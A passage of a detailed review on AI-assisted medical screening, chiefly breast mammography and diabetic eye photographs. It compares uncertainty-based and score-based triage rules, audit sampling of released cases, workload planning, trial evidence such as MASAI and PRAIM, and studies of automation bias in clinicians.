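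Other methods spread the work among readers. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) limits each reader's long-run workload and learns during use which cases each reader is good at. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let a reader's accuracy change with workload. In one of their examples, it starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the reader warms up, and falls towards 70% with fatigue. Their method sets lower and upper limits on the reader's share of cases, and it was more accurate than methods that assume constant accuracy. But the readers were simulated with the same kind of fatigue curve that the method was trained on, so results with real radiologists could differ.

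A programme can put a second test between the tool and the clinician. The second check in the later version of COMPOSER more than doubled the share of alerts that were correct. In screening, however, a second check will miss some cancers that the tool caught. If the tool passes on 95% of cancers and a second model passes on 90% of those, clinicians see only 85.5%, so the programme has to calibrate the two steps together. When the problem is a blurred image, repeating the photograph is safer.

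Adding tomosynthesis, a mammogram taken as a series of thin slices, can also settle uncertain cases, but it takes time to read. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated synthesized mammography as a standalone alternative to digital mammography*, 12 readers took an average of 55 seconds for an ordinary mammogram and 123 seconds with tomosynthesis added. *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* estimates that adding it only for women with high software scores would raise total reading time by 6% to 27%, depending on the cut-off and on whether radiologists still read the ordinary mammogram.

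The remaining option is to add staff, which may cost less than expected. In the quota table, raising the share of women reviewed from 20% to 44% adds 2,400 reviews per 10,000 women. With two readers spending 67 seconds each per review, that takes 89 hours, or roughly nine hours for each additional cancer that reaches a clinician. The readers would still have to spot those cancers, and the extra recalls would also take time.

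### Auditing released cases

Nobody learns whether a tool was right to release a case unless someone checks. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system which receives correct answers only for deferred cases can become too confident about a type of case, stop deferring it, and never receive the evidence that would correct the error. Their method counters this by assuming low accuracy for any type of case with few reviews. A screening programme can check releases by having clinicians read a random sample of them.

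If a sample of n released cases contains no cancer, the programme can be 95% sure that the cancer rate among releases is below about 3/n. A clean sample of 300 therefore shows only that the rate is below 1%. The prevalence among all screened women is 0.8%, so a tool that released women at random would produce a clean sample of 300 about 9% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. The Johns Hopkins projection had roughly that rate among releases, and its release miss rate was still 7.5%.

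The reader in an audit also misses some cancers. If the reader finds 63% of them, like the first reader in the English data, 3,000 readings that find no cancer show only that the cancer rate is below about 0.16%.

In the German study, radiologists read every mammogram that the software had tagged as normal, which amounts to a very large audit. Among 154,891 such examinations in the group that used the software, they found 20 cancers, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists could not see the tag, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. Neither figure includes cancers that surfaced after a clear screen. The difference could be partly chance, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software, but it is still a good reason to mix unlabelled audit cases into the ordinary worklist.

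### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software has long produced more alerts than staff can attend to. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% (median 87%) for drug interaction warnings. It also describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them unimportant in hindsight. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

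Clinicians can override alerts less often when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of them, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency departments, 52% in family and internal medicine and 57% in rheumatology. Earlier use of such a painkiller explained most of the overrides. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken one before, but only 37 of the 949 warnings (4%) for patients with no record of doing so.

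An override is therefore not proof of fatigue, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, also argues. It advises managers to track how many alerts each role receives, how quickly staff respond, why they override and what happens to the patients. Evidence on alert volume itself is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those who received fewer than 10. Some of the study's data were self-reported, and it did not follow nurses over time. The review adds that remedies such as ranking alerts by severity have worked only at single hospitals.

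Override rates for drug alerts do not apply directly to screening, because reading a deferred mammogram is scheduled work rather than an interruption. But the deferred group in the Johns Hopkins projection has only one cancer per 97 women, so most of those reviews will also find no cancer.

### A plan for 10,000 women

Suppose a centre screens 10,000 women over 200 working days and uses the Johns Hopkins cut-offs. It limits the release miss rate to 10% and calibrates on 80 cancers from earlier screening. Under the rule from the previous section, the cut-off can release at most seven of these cancers, and a cut-off of 43 releases six. The 10% limit holds on average over calibration sets, but the centre can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%.

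Two radiologists read every flagged and deferred mammogram, and one reads a random sample of 3,000 released ones. The reading times are the German averages of 67 seconds for a reviewed case and 39 seconds for a released one.

| Route | Women | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, read the same day | 308 | 616 | 11 |
| Defer, read in batches | 3,298 | 6,596 | 123 |
| Release, with audit | 3,000 | 3,000 | 33 |
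| Release, without reading | 3,394 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,212 | 167 |

Reading all 10,000 mammograms twice would take about 273 hours, so the plan saves 106 hours. If each recall takes an hour, 106 extra recalls would cancel the saving, and that would raise the recall rate by only about one percentage point. The audit uses a large part of the time that the tool frees up, but a programme ten times the size would need the same 3,000 audit readings, or 5% of its releases.

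If the radiologists have 200 hours for this work, they will be busy 83% of the time. The centre can expect about 18 reviews a day, and between 11 and 25 on most days. When reviews exceed capacity, the centre first lets deferred cases wait for up to two weeks. If that is not enough, one radiologist reads the deferred cases instead of two, which saves 61 hours but misses some cancers that the second reader would have caught. The centre raises the release cut-off only if the people responsible for the programme agree to a higher limit on missed cancers.

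If the projection is right, about three of the 3,000 audited women have cancer, the reader will find about two of them, and the chance of finding five or more is only about 4%. If the reader does find five or more, the centre stops releasing women, has clinicians read every mammogram and recalibrates the tool.

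## Evidence from breast and diabetic eye screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence on rules that send uncertain cases to clinicians, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers (2026) describes the Dutch system, in which two radiologists assess each examination independently. If they disagree, one of them looks again and may ask a third to decide. In 2024 the programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 2.3% of them and found cancer in 0.72%. It also misses about one in four breast cancers, which are then found within two years of a clear result.

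### The Utrecht study

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested whether software could take over mammogram readings when its confidence was high. Their paper, *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women screened in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. The study was retrospective, so radiologists had read every mammogram years earlier, and the researchers calculated what would have happened under a different rule.

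The software gives each examination a score from 1 to 100 for the probability of cancer, and a separate uncertainty value. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. If it is below the threshold, the software alone decides whether to recall the woman. Some women are therefore recalled without any clinician having looked at their images, which is a fourth route alongside release, flag and defer.

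The researchers split the women into two equal halves and chose the thresholds on one half. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, a summary of the paper, explains the criterion. The rule had to send radiologists as few examinations as possible while finding at least as many cancers as double reading, with no more recalls. On the other half, it gave these results:

| | Double reading | Software decides when certain | Software decides everything |
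|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 | Similar, by design |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 52.8 |

(Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, and The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* print some of these rates as percentages, which makes them ten times too high.)

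Overall, the software found fewer cancers than double reading by radiologists at the same specificity (61.6% against 72.3%), according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance*. Its AUC was 0.92 across all examinations, 0.96 on those classed as certain by their uncertainty value, and 0.87 on the rest. In the certain group, its sensitivity was 85.4%, against 88.9% for double reading, a difference that was not statistically significant.

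Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the software rated uncertain. In the published figures, there were 9.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the certain group and 8.6 in the uncertain group. If double reading found 88.9% of the cancers in the certain group and 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations overall, it found only about 63% of those in the uncertain group. Most of the cancers that this arrangement misses are therefore in mammograms that two radiologists read. Radiologists might make the best use of the time saved on easy examinations by spending it on these mammograms.

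Younger women and women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result. Among the women with cancer, those with uncertain results did not clearly differ from those with certain results in age at diagnosis, tumour size or type of cancer.

### Who the software would recall alone

RSNA's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) states that software would make "the decision to recall 19% of women" without a radiologist. The 19% is the share of recalled women whom the software alone would recall, or about 4.5 per 1,000 screened. It cannot be the share of all women screened, because the whole programme recalls only 2.4% of them.

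Verboom notes in the same release that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also check the software's recalls. This would add very little to their workload, raising the share of examinations they read from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

The released women are a much larger group, nearly 38% of everyone screened. If the same split held across the Dutch programme, about 330,000 women a year would get a clear result without a radiologist seeing their images. In the test half, the original readers had found cancer in only one of the released women, a 52-year-old with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. One of her two readers had also judged the breast normal.

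That single case understates the release miss rate. At 85.4% sensitivity, the software would have missed about 11 of the roughly 77 cancers in the certain group. The test half contained about 188 cancers, so the release miss rate was around 6%. Double reading had also missed nearly all of these 11, so the detection rate hardly changed.

The images used to set the thresholds and those used to test them came from the same screening unit and the same manufacturer's machines. Given the earlier evidence on scanners, the thresholds would need resetting elsewhere. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably not carry over to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The study did not measure reading time, so the time saved may be less than 38%, as the German reading times suggested.

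### What the uncertainty value measures

The researchers compared eight uncertainty measures, three of which allowed the software to take over some examinations without worse results. The best was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. The software finds suspicious regions, and a neural network then estimates the probability p that each one is cancer. For two possible answers, entropy in bits is

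−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An earlier conference paper from the group, *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (2024), explains the averaging. Verboom, Kroes and colleagues ran each region through a network several times, randomly skipping some of its layers, and compared the variance of the outputs with the entropy of their average as measures of uncertainty. On the half of the regions with the least uncertainty, the network's sensitivity was 96.9% using variance and 97.1% using entropy, at the same specificity as the radiologists. For all regions it was 92.1%.

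The published examples show that the entropy is not that of the score a radiologist would see. A score of 40 has an entropy of 0.97 if it is read as a probability of 40%, but the paper gives that examination an uncertainty of 0.86. The explanation is that the uncertainty comes from a single region, while the score combines all the regions in the examination and has its own scale. Solving the formula backwards gives the region's probability in each of the three published cases:

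| Score shown for the examination | Entropy if the score were a probability | Published uncertainty | Region probability that would give it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 13% | Release |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 28% | Two radiologists |
| 44 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 42% | Two radiologists |

All three women had cancer, and the software on its own would have recalled none of them. The uncertainty value sent two of them to radiologists, who had recalled both.

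The threshold in the table lies somewhere between 0.57 and 0.86. A woman therefore counts as certain if her most suspicious region has a probability below a cut-off somewhere between 13% and 28%, or above one between 72% and 87%. In effect, the rule is just a pair of cut-offs on one number. Like a prediction set, it ignores the spread between the repeated runs. This did little harm here, as *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the simplest measures to calculate worked at least as well as those that used the spread.

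These probabilities cannot be estimated risks in the sense used so far. Fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so a true risk of 13% would be a reason to recall a woman.

### Uncertainty against a plain score

The researchers also tried a rule that ignored uncertainty and sent the examinations with the highest scores to double reading. To keep detection and recall at the level of double reading, radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations under this rule, compared with 61.9% under the uncertainty rule.

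This looks like strong evidence for measuring uncertainty, but the uncertainty rule can also recall women by itself, whereas the score rule only releases women and leaves every recall to radiologists. In a replay of past decisions, the score rule can therefore miss cancers that radiologists found but cannot find any that they missed. If it must detect at least as many cancers as double reading, one cancer with an unusually low score is enough to keep it from releasing many women. The uncertainty rule can make up for a lost cancer by finding one that the radiologists missed, so some of its advantage may come from its ability to recall women.

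A score rule with two cut-offs would be a fairer comparison. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes a simulation of such a rule by Lauritzen and colleagues on 114,421 Danish mammograms. The software cleared women with scores below 5 out of 10, recalled those above 9.989, and left the rest to two radiologists. It found 6.81 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.91 for double reading, and recalls fell from 2.53% to 2.06%. The Danish and Dutch studies used different software and different women, so their results cannot show which kind of rule is better.

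### Decision referral in Germany

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested an approach called decision referral. They trained a network on data from six German screening sites and tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two others. Scores below a lower cut-off counted as confidently normal, and scores above an upper cut-off counted as confidently suspicious. A radiologist decided the cases in between.

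On its own, the software was worse than the average single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% compared with 87.2%. Combining the two raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. The software correctly removed 63.0% of the examinations from the reading list as normal.

The study was a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every confident answer from the software. It included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition and interval cancers did not count. The result therefore shows that software can improve on one reader, but not what would happen to women whose cancers both readers missed. Vara, which develops the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

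Eisemann and colleagues then studied Vara's product in routine use in the PRAIM project, which analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the software made no decisions. Its "normal" tags and warnings, described earlier, come from cut-offs on a score between 0 and 1, set to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger the warning for 1.5%.

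After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it.

PRAIM was observational, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some opened the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and read the harder ones in another program. The researchers discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan to correct for it. Before the correction, the detection rates were closer together, at 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The detection result held up under several other adjustment methods, but the claim that recalls did not rise depends heavily on the correction.

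The warnings seem to have produced much of the increase in cancer detection. They led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist could have caught some of them. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, some of which would never have harmed the woman. Figures on interval cancers, which would help show how many of the extra diagnoses mattered, were not yet available.

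If nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that the software tagged normal, cancer detection would still have been an estimated 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15.0% lower. But this estimate could include only cancers that screening had found, not those that appeared later.

### Triage by risk in Sweden

The MASAI trial used Transpara's exam score to sort women by risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the software's marks on mammograms scored 8 or above. They recalled women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

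Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the only saving in readings came from dropping the second reading for about nine examinations in ten. That should cut readings by about 45%, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a reduction of 44%. It also reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it.

MASAI is the only study of the four that randomised women, and the only one whose main outcome was interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the group with ordinary double reading, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just does so. The interval is still consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to an increase of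 18%, or about 0.3 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, at the same specificity. It improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which makes overdiagnosis less of a worry than in PRAIM. The software group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers that had grown beyond 2 cm or spread locally (38 against 48), though the paper presents these counts as descriptive.

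The trial tested a package. The software chose the number of readers and also showed radiologists where to look, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the triage. The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | Design | How the software routes cases | Women whose images no radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Retrospective | Entropy of the most suspicious region | 38%, including about 0.4% recalled |
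| Leibig and colleagues | Retrospective | Two cut-offs on the score | At least 63%, in simulation |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Observational | Two cut-offs on the score | None (57% in a calculation) |
| MASAI | Randomised | One cut-off on the score | None |

The strongest evidence therefore comes from the lowest-risk programme, MASAI. It supports replacing the second radiologist for women with low scores, but gives no direct evidence about clearing them without a radiologist reading their mammograms.

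### Pooled results and the British trial

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* combined 13 studies with about a million examinations. Each result is a ratio to ordinary reading, so 1.00 means no difference.

| How programmes used the software | Cancer detection | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| In place of one radiologist | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
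| Marks shown to radiologists | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | No clear rise |

Triage reduced the number of first readings by 44% to 70%. It looks like the best choice in this comparison because, when software replaces a radiologist, other radiologists have to settle its disagreements with the remaining reader.

However, the triage row combines very different rules, including automatic release, automatic recall and MASAI's extra reader for high scores. Only two of the 13 studies were prospective. The search ended in January 2024, so the analysis includes an early report from MASAI but not PRAIM or the Utrecht study.

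Individual studies show that releasing women can reduce cancer detection even when the average does not show a loss. In a Swedish tomosynthesis simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues, the software released roughly half of the examinations. Recalls fell from 3.60% to 2.81%, but cancer detection also fell, from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, a statistically significant loss of about one cancer in 20. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a more recent Norwegian study, also retrospective, of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which triage could have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

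*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one software product, has shown an increase in cancer detection. It names a randomised trial in a second health system as a priority. (The review also says that interval cancer results are still awaited in every trial, which the final MASAI report has overtaken.)

A British trial, EDITH, could fill that gap. The UK government announced it in February 2025, and it is planned to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. It will test whether software can let one radiologist do the work that now takes two. It has no published results yet. Its question is closer to MASAI's than to the Utrecht study's, because a radiologist would still read each mammogram.

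### Eye photographs that software cannot grade

Researchers tried uncertainty-based referral on eye photographs before mammograms. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Christian Leibig, who later led the German mammography simulation, and colleagues used dropout sampling to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, in photographs. They ranked the predictions by uncertainty and set aside the least certain ones for a doctor. With between 0% and 20% of predictions set aside, depending on the network and dataset, the rest exceeded 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which they cite as the levels the British health service recommends.

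In clinics, some eye photographs are so dark or blurred that the software gives no grade. The patient cannot be released, because nobody has checked the eye, so she needs a new photograph or an examination by a person.

The share of ungradable photographs depends on the setting. In the trial that led to US approval of IDx-DR, a system that diagnoses retinopathy without a doctor, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants. The operators followed a fixed procedure and could use eye drops to widen the pupil. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use Google's system in Thai clinics, some of which had poor lighting. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. It sometimes rejected photographs with a slight blur or a dark patch even when it could have made a confident prediction. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist,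 often at another site, even if their eyes were healthy.

Ungradable images can add many referrals to a clinic's workload. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 patients have disease that needs a specialist, and that the software has the accuracy reported for IDx-DR, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 4% of patients have ungradable images, the clinic refers about 204 people, 40 of them because of image quality. If 21% do, it refers about 345, more than half of them (210) because of image quality.

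Retaking the picture, using eye drops or improving the lighting would probably help such a clinic more than a better uncertainty measure. Both field figures are several years old, and newer cameras and software may reject fewer images. A programme should count its own ungradable cases and include them in the review rate, because leaving them out overstates the software's accuracy and understates the workload.

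### The comparison that is missing

No trial has yet randomised women between routing by confidence and routing by risk. MASAI compared risk-based triage with ordinary double reading. The Utrecht study compared an uncertainty rule with a score rule, but it used past mammograms and allowed only one of the rules to recall women automatically.

If both rules led to 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women, the trial would need about 295,000 women per group, with about 470 interval cancers in each, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in the interval cancer rate. MASAI ruled out a 20% increase with about 53,000 women per group because its software group had fewer interval cancers than the control group. A trial of that size would succeed less than one time in four if the two groups' true rates were equal.

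A replay of existing mammograms would be a cheaper first step. Researchers could apply both rules to the same women, let both recall women, and set both to the same review rate. The similarity between entropy and a pair of cut-offs suggests that the rules might release nearly the same women, in which case the large trial would hardly be worth running. If the rules differed, researchers could look at the cancers among the women whom only one rule released. A replay cannot show whether radiologists read differently when the software has removed the easy cases from their list.

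## How clinicians respond to uncertainty flags

Tests of CoDoC showed that deferring to a clinician helps only where the clinician does better than the software. A deferral rule picks out cases that are hard for the software, and these may be hard for people too.

### Comparing reader and software on deferred cases

A programme can test this by applying the rule to past cases whose outcomes it knows. For each deferred case, it compares the answer the software would have given if forced to choose with the answer of a clinician who did not see the software's result. Suppose 25% of the deferred cancers are caught only by the clinician and 10% only by the software, while both or neither catch the rest. Review then raises sensitivity among deferred cases by 15 percentage points, which the programme can weigh against any change in false alarms. A study needs about 120 deferred cancers to have an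 80% chance of detecting that gain. The Johns Hopkins projection has 34 deferred cancers per 10,000 women, so the test would need the records of about 35,000 women.

In the Utrecht study, the cases the software classed as uncertain were also hard for radiologists, but review still seems to have been worthwhile. Double reading found about 63% of the cancers in the uncertain group. If the software used one recall threshold throughout, the published figures imply that it would have found only about 45% of them.

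Software and radiologists also miss partly different cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 cancers. Of the 15 that at least one of five radiologists missed, six were lobular cancers, which tend to spread without forming a clear lump. The software missed eight, seven of which were masses, and these eight were smaller on average (10 mm against 16 mm).

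A clinician's review is most likely to help when she has information that the software lacks. Hullman and colleagues point out that when a person and a statistical model work from the same information, the person usually does worse on average. A reviewer who also has the woman's earlier mammograms and reported symptoms is more likely to resolve a deferred case than one who only looks at the same four images again.

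### What a deferral message changes

Past readings are a poor guide if clinicians behave differently once they know that the software has deferred. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each one decided how to treat nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases came without software. In the other six, a model estimated the likelihood of each cause. Half of the clinicians saw all its estimates. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong estimate and a few right ones. The results for these harmful estimates were:

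| | No software | Wrong estimates shown | Estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong estimates removed the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in omitted treatments was. Omitted treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The clinicians who had used it were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small for firm comparisons between subgroups.

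Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed that they understood the message. Clinicians may also have thought more readily of the conditions the software did display. This second explanation would matter less in breast screening, where a deferred mammogram has no competing diagnosis on the screen. The cases without software always came first, so fatigue may have contributed too. But if deferral made radiologists more inclined to clear women, it would cause missed cancers, the errors that the review is meant to prevent.

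The experiment provides little evidence about how well a real deferral rule would choose its cases, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Even with that advantage, clinicians did no better than without software.

### Three zones at RSNA 2026

A mammography study presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America had a more encouraging result. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes how Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do sorted the software's results into three zones. Readers could rely on positive results in the rule-in zone and negative results in the rule-out zone. In the uncertain zone, the system suggested that they use their own judgement.

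Mean sensitivity was 95% with the zones, 73.3% with standard software and 61.7% without software. (The summary above Hall's article gives 93% for the zones.) The negative predictive value (the share of cleared women who are healthy) was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%, respectively. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

These figures do not apply to screening. Readers who find 61.7% of cancers can have a negative predictive value of 66.4% only if roughly half of the women in the test had cancer. At a prevalence of 0.8%, the same readers would have a negative predictive value above 99%, with or without help.

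The unchanged AUC is also hard to reconcile with the large gain in sensitivity. If readers had found a third more of all the cancers at the same specificity, their AUC should have risen clearly. Either the study was too small to detect the rise, or readers became more willing to recall all patients and the study was too small to detect the fall in specificity. Hall's article does not give the number of readers or cases. Bahl told Hall that larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations are still needed.

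### Prediction sets in use

A prediction set gives a clinician more information than a deferral alone. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial that asked members of the public to name objects photographed from odd angles, label the emotion in online comments, or classify names in sentences. People worked alone, with the model's three most likely labels, or with a conformal set. The researchers calibrated the sets and the three-label lists to contain the right answer about equally often. In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the three-label lists, but the sets did not always make them faster than working alone.

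The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from people reading a long set as a warning and how much from having fewer wrong labels to consider.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a large online experiment in which the usefulness of prediction sets depended on how difficult the images were. On easy images, the sets were no better, and sometimes worse, than showing the single most likely label or a list of fixed length. The sets helped somewhat on images unlike the model's training data, especially when they were small. This is a drawback for screening, because difficult cases usually produce large sets.

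There is less evidence from clinicians. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave 62 cardiologists either one suggested reading of a heart tracing or a set of possible readings. Those given sets were more accurate. In complex cases the difference was 0.53 standard deviations, which would put a typical cardiologist with sets ahead of about 70% of those with single readings. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience, and written explanations helped further. The researchers used a "Wizard of Oz" design, staging advice that participants believed came from a working system. The study therefore tested the format of the advice, and a real model's sets might contain less sensible alternatives.

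Hullman and colleagues argue that a prediction set does not show readers how to choose among its labels, which is the most important step. In Zhang and Kamali's experiment, some participants decided on a label first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others considered only the labels in the set. These strategies can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a doctor thinks a rash is eczema (60%), psoriasis (38%) or a skin lymphoma (2%), and would take a biopsy if the chance of lymphoma were at least 10%. A model then gives a prediction set with 90% coverage that contains psoriasis and lymphoma. If the doctor gives these two diagnoses a combined probability of 90% and keeps her original odds between them, she gets 4.5% for lymphoma and doesn't take a biopsy. If she rules out eczema and treats the two as equally likely, she gets 50% and takes one. Neither calculation is right,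 because the 90% is an average across patients and doesn't apply to this particular set.

A third doctor might choose the action whose worst outcome across the listed diagnoses is least bad, and also take a biopsy. Kiyani and colleagues (2025), cited by Hullman and colleagues, find that prediction sets are optimal for such cautious decision makers. This approach works well when the dangerous diagnosis is treatable and the test is cheap. It also requires sets without implausible labels, and many sets in the cervical smear study included them.

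In breast screening, a deferred woman's prediction set normally contains both labels, cancer and no cancer, so the cautious rule of recalling anyone whose set includes cancer would recall every deferred woman. In the Johns Hopkins projection, that would mean 3,298 recalls to find 34 cancers. With only two labels, the set can be used to choose which mammograms a radiologist reads, but it doesn't help her read them. An estimated risk is more useful for that, because she can compare it with the recall threshold.

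### Wrong advice and missing marks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from new software. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82% and 46% of the time. A real product would presumably be wrong less often, but its errors might then be harder to anticipate.

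The more important danger for triage is a cancer that the software does not mark. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the British screening programme interpret 60 mammograms, then repeat the task six weeks later with commercial software. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the software missed. Eye tracking showed that they also fixated slightly less often on these images (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47).

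Readers' specificity on healthy breasts that the software wrongly marked rose from 21% to 39% when they used the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a case that suggests why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a healthy woman for recall when they worked alone, but only two did when the software showed marks with scores of 10 and 35 out of 100. The low scores probably reassured them. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

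The study was small, its cases were deliberately difficult, and the readers had little practice with the software. Its result is consistent with evidence from routine screening, where German radiologists spent less time on mammograms tagged normal and found fewer cancers in them. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with software looked longer at marked areas and less at the rest of the breast. RSNA reports that the 12 radiologists in that study were more accurate overall with the software, with no evidence of a change in average reading time. Focusing on marked areas can be efficient, but the benefit depends on the software marking the right places.

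Sossavi and colleagues found radiologists less trusting of software. They randomised whether the second reader saw annotations from software or from another radiologist, and whether that reader knew the source. The final decision was correct less often when the first reader was software (80.8% versus 85.0%), mainly because the software raised more false alarms. But when first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with software as the first reader.

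Telling second readers whether the software or a radiologist had read first raised their rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. These rates do not match the published counts, which give 12% of all readings or 48% of first-reader errors, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the software had correctly marked, about one in twelve of its correct marks. They dismissed none that a radiologist had marked.

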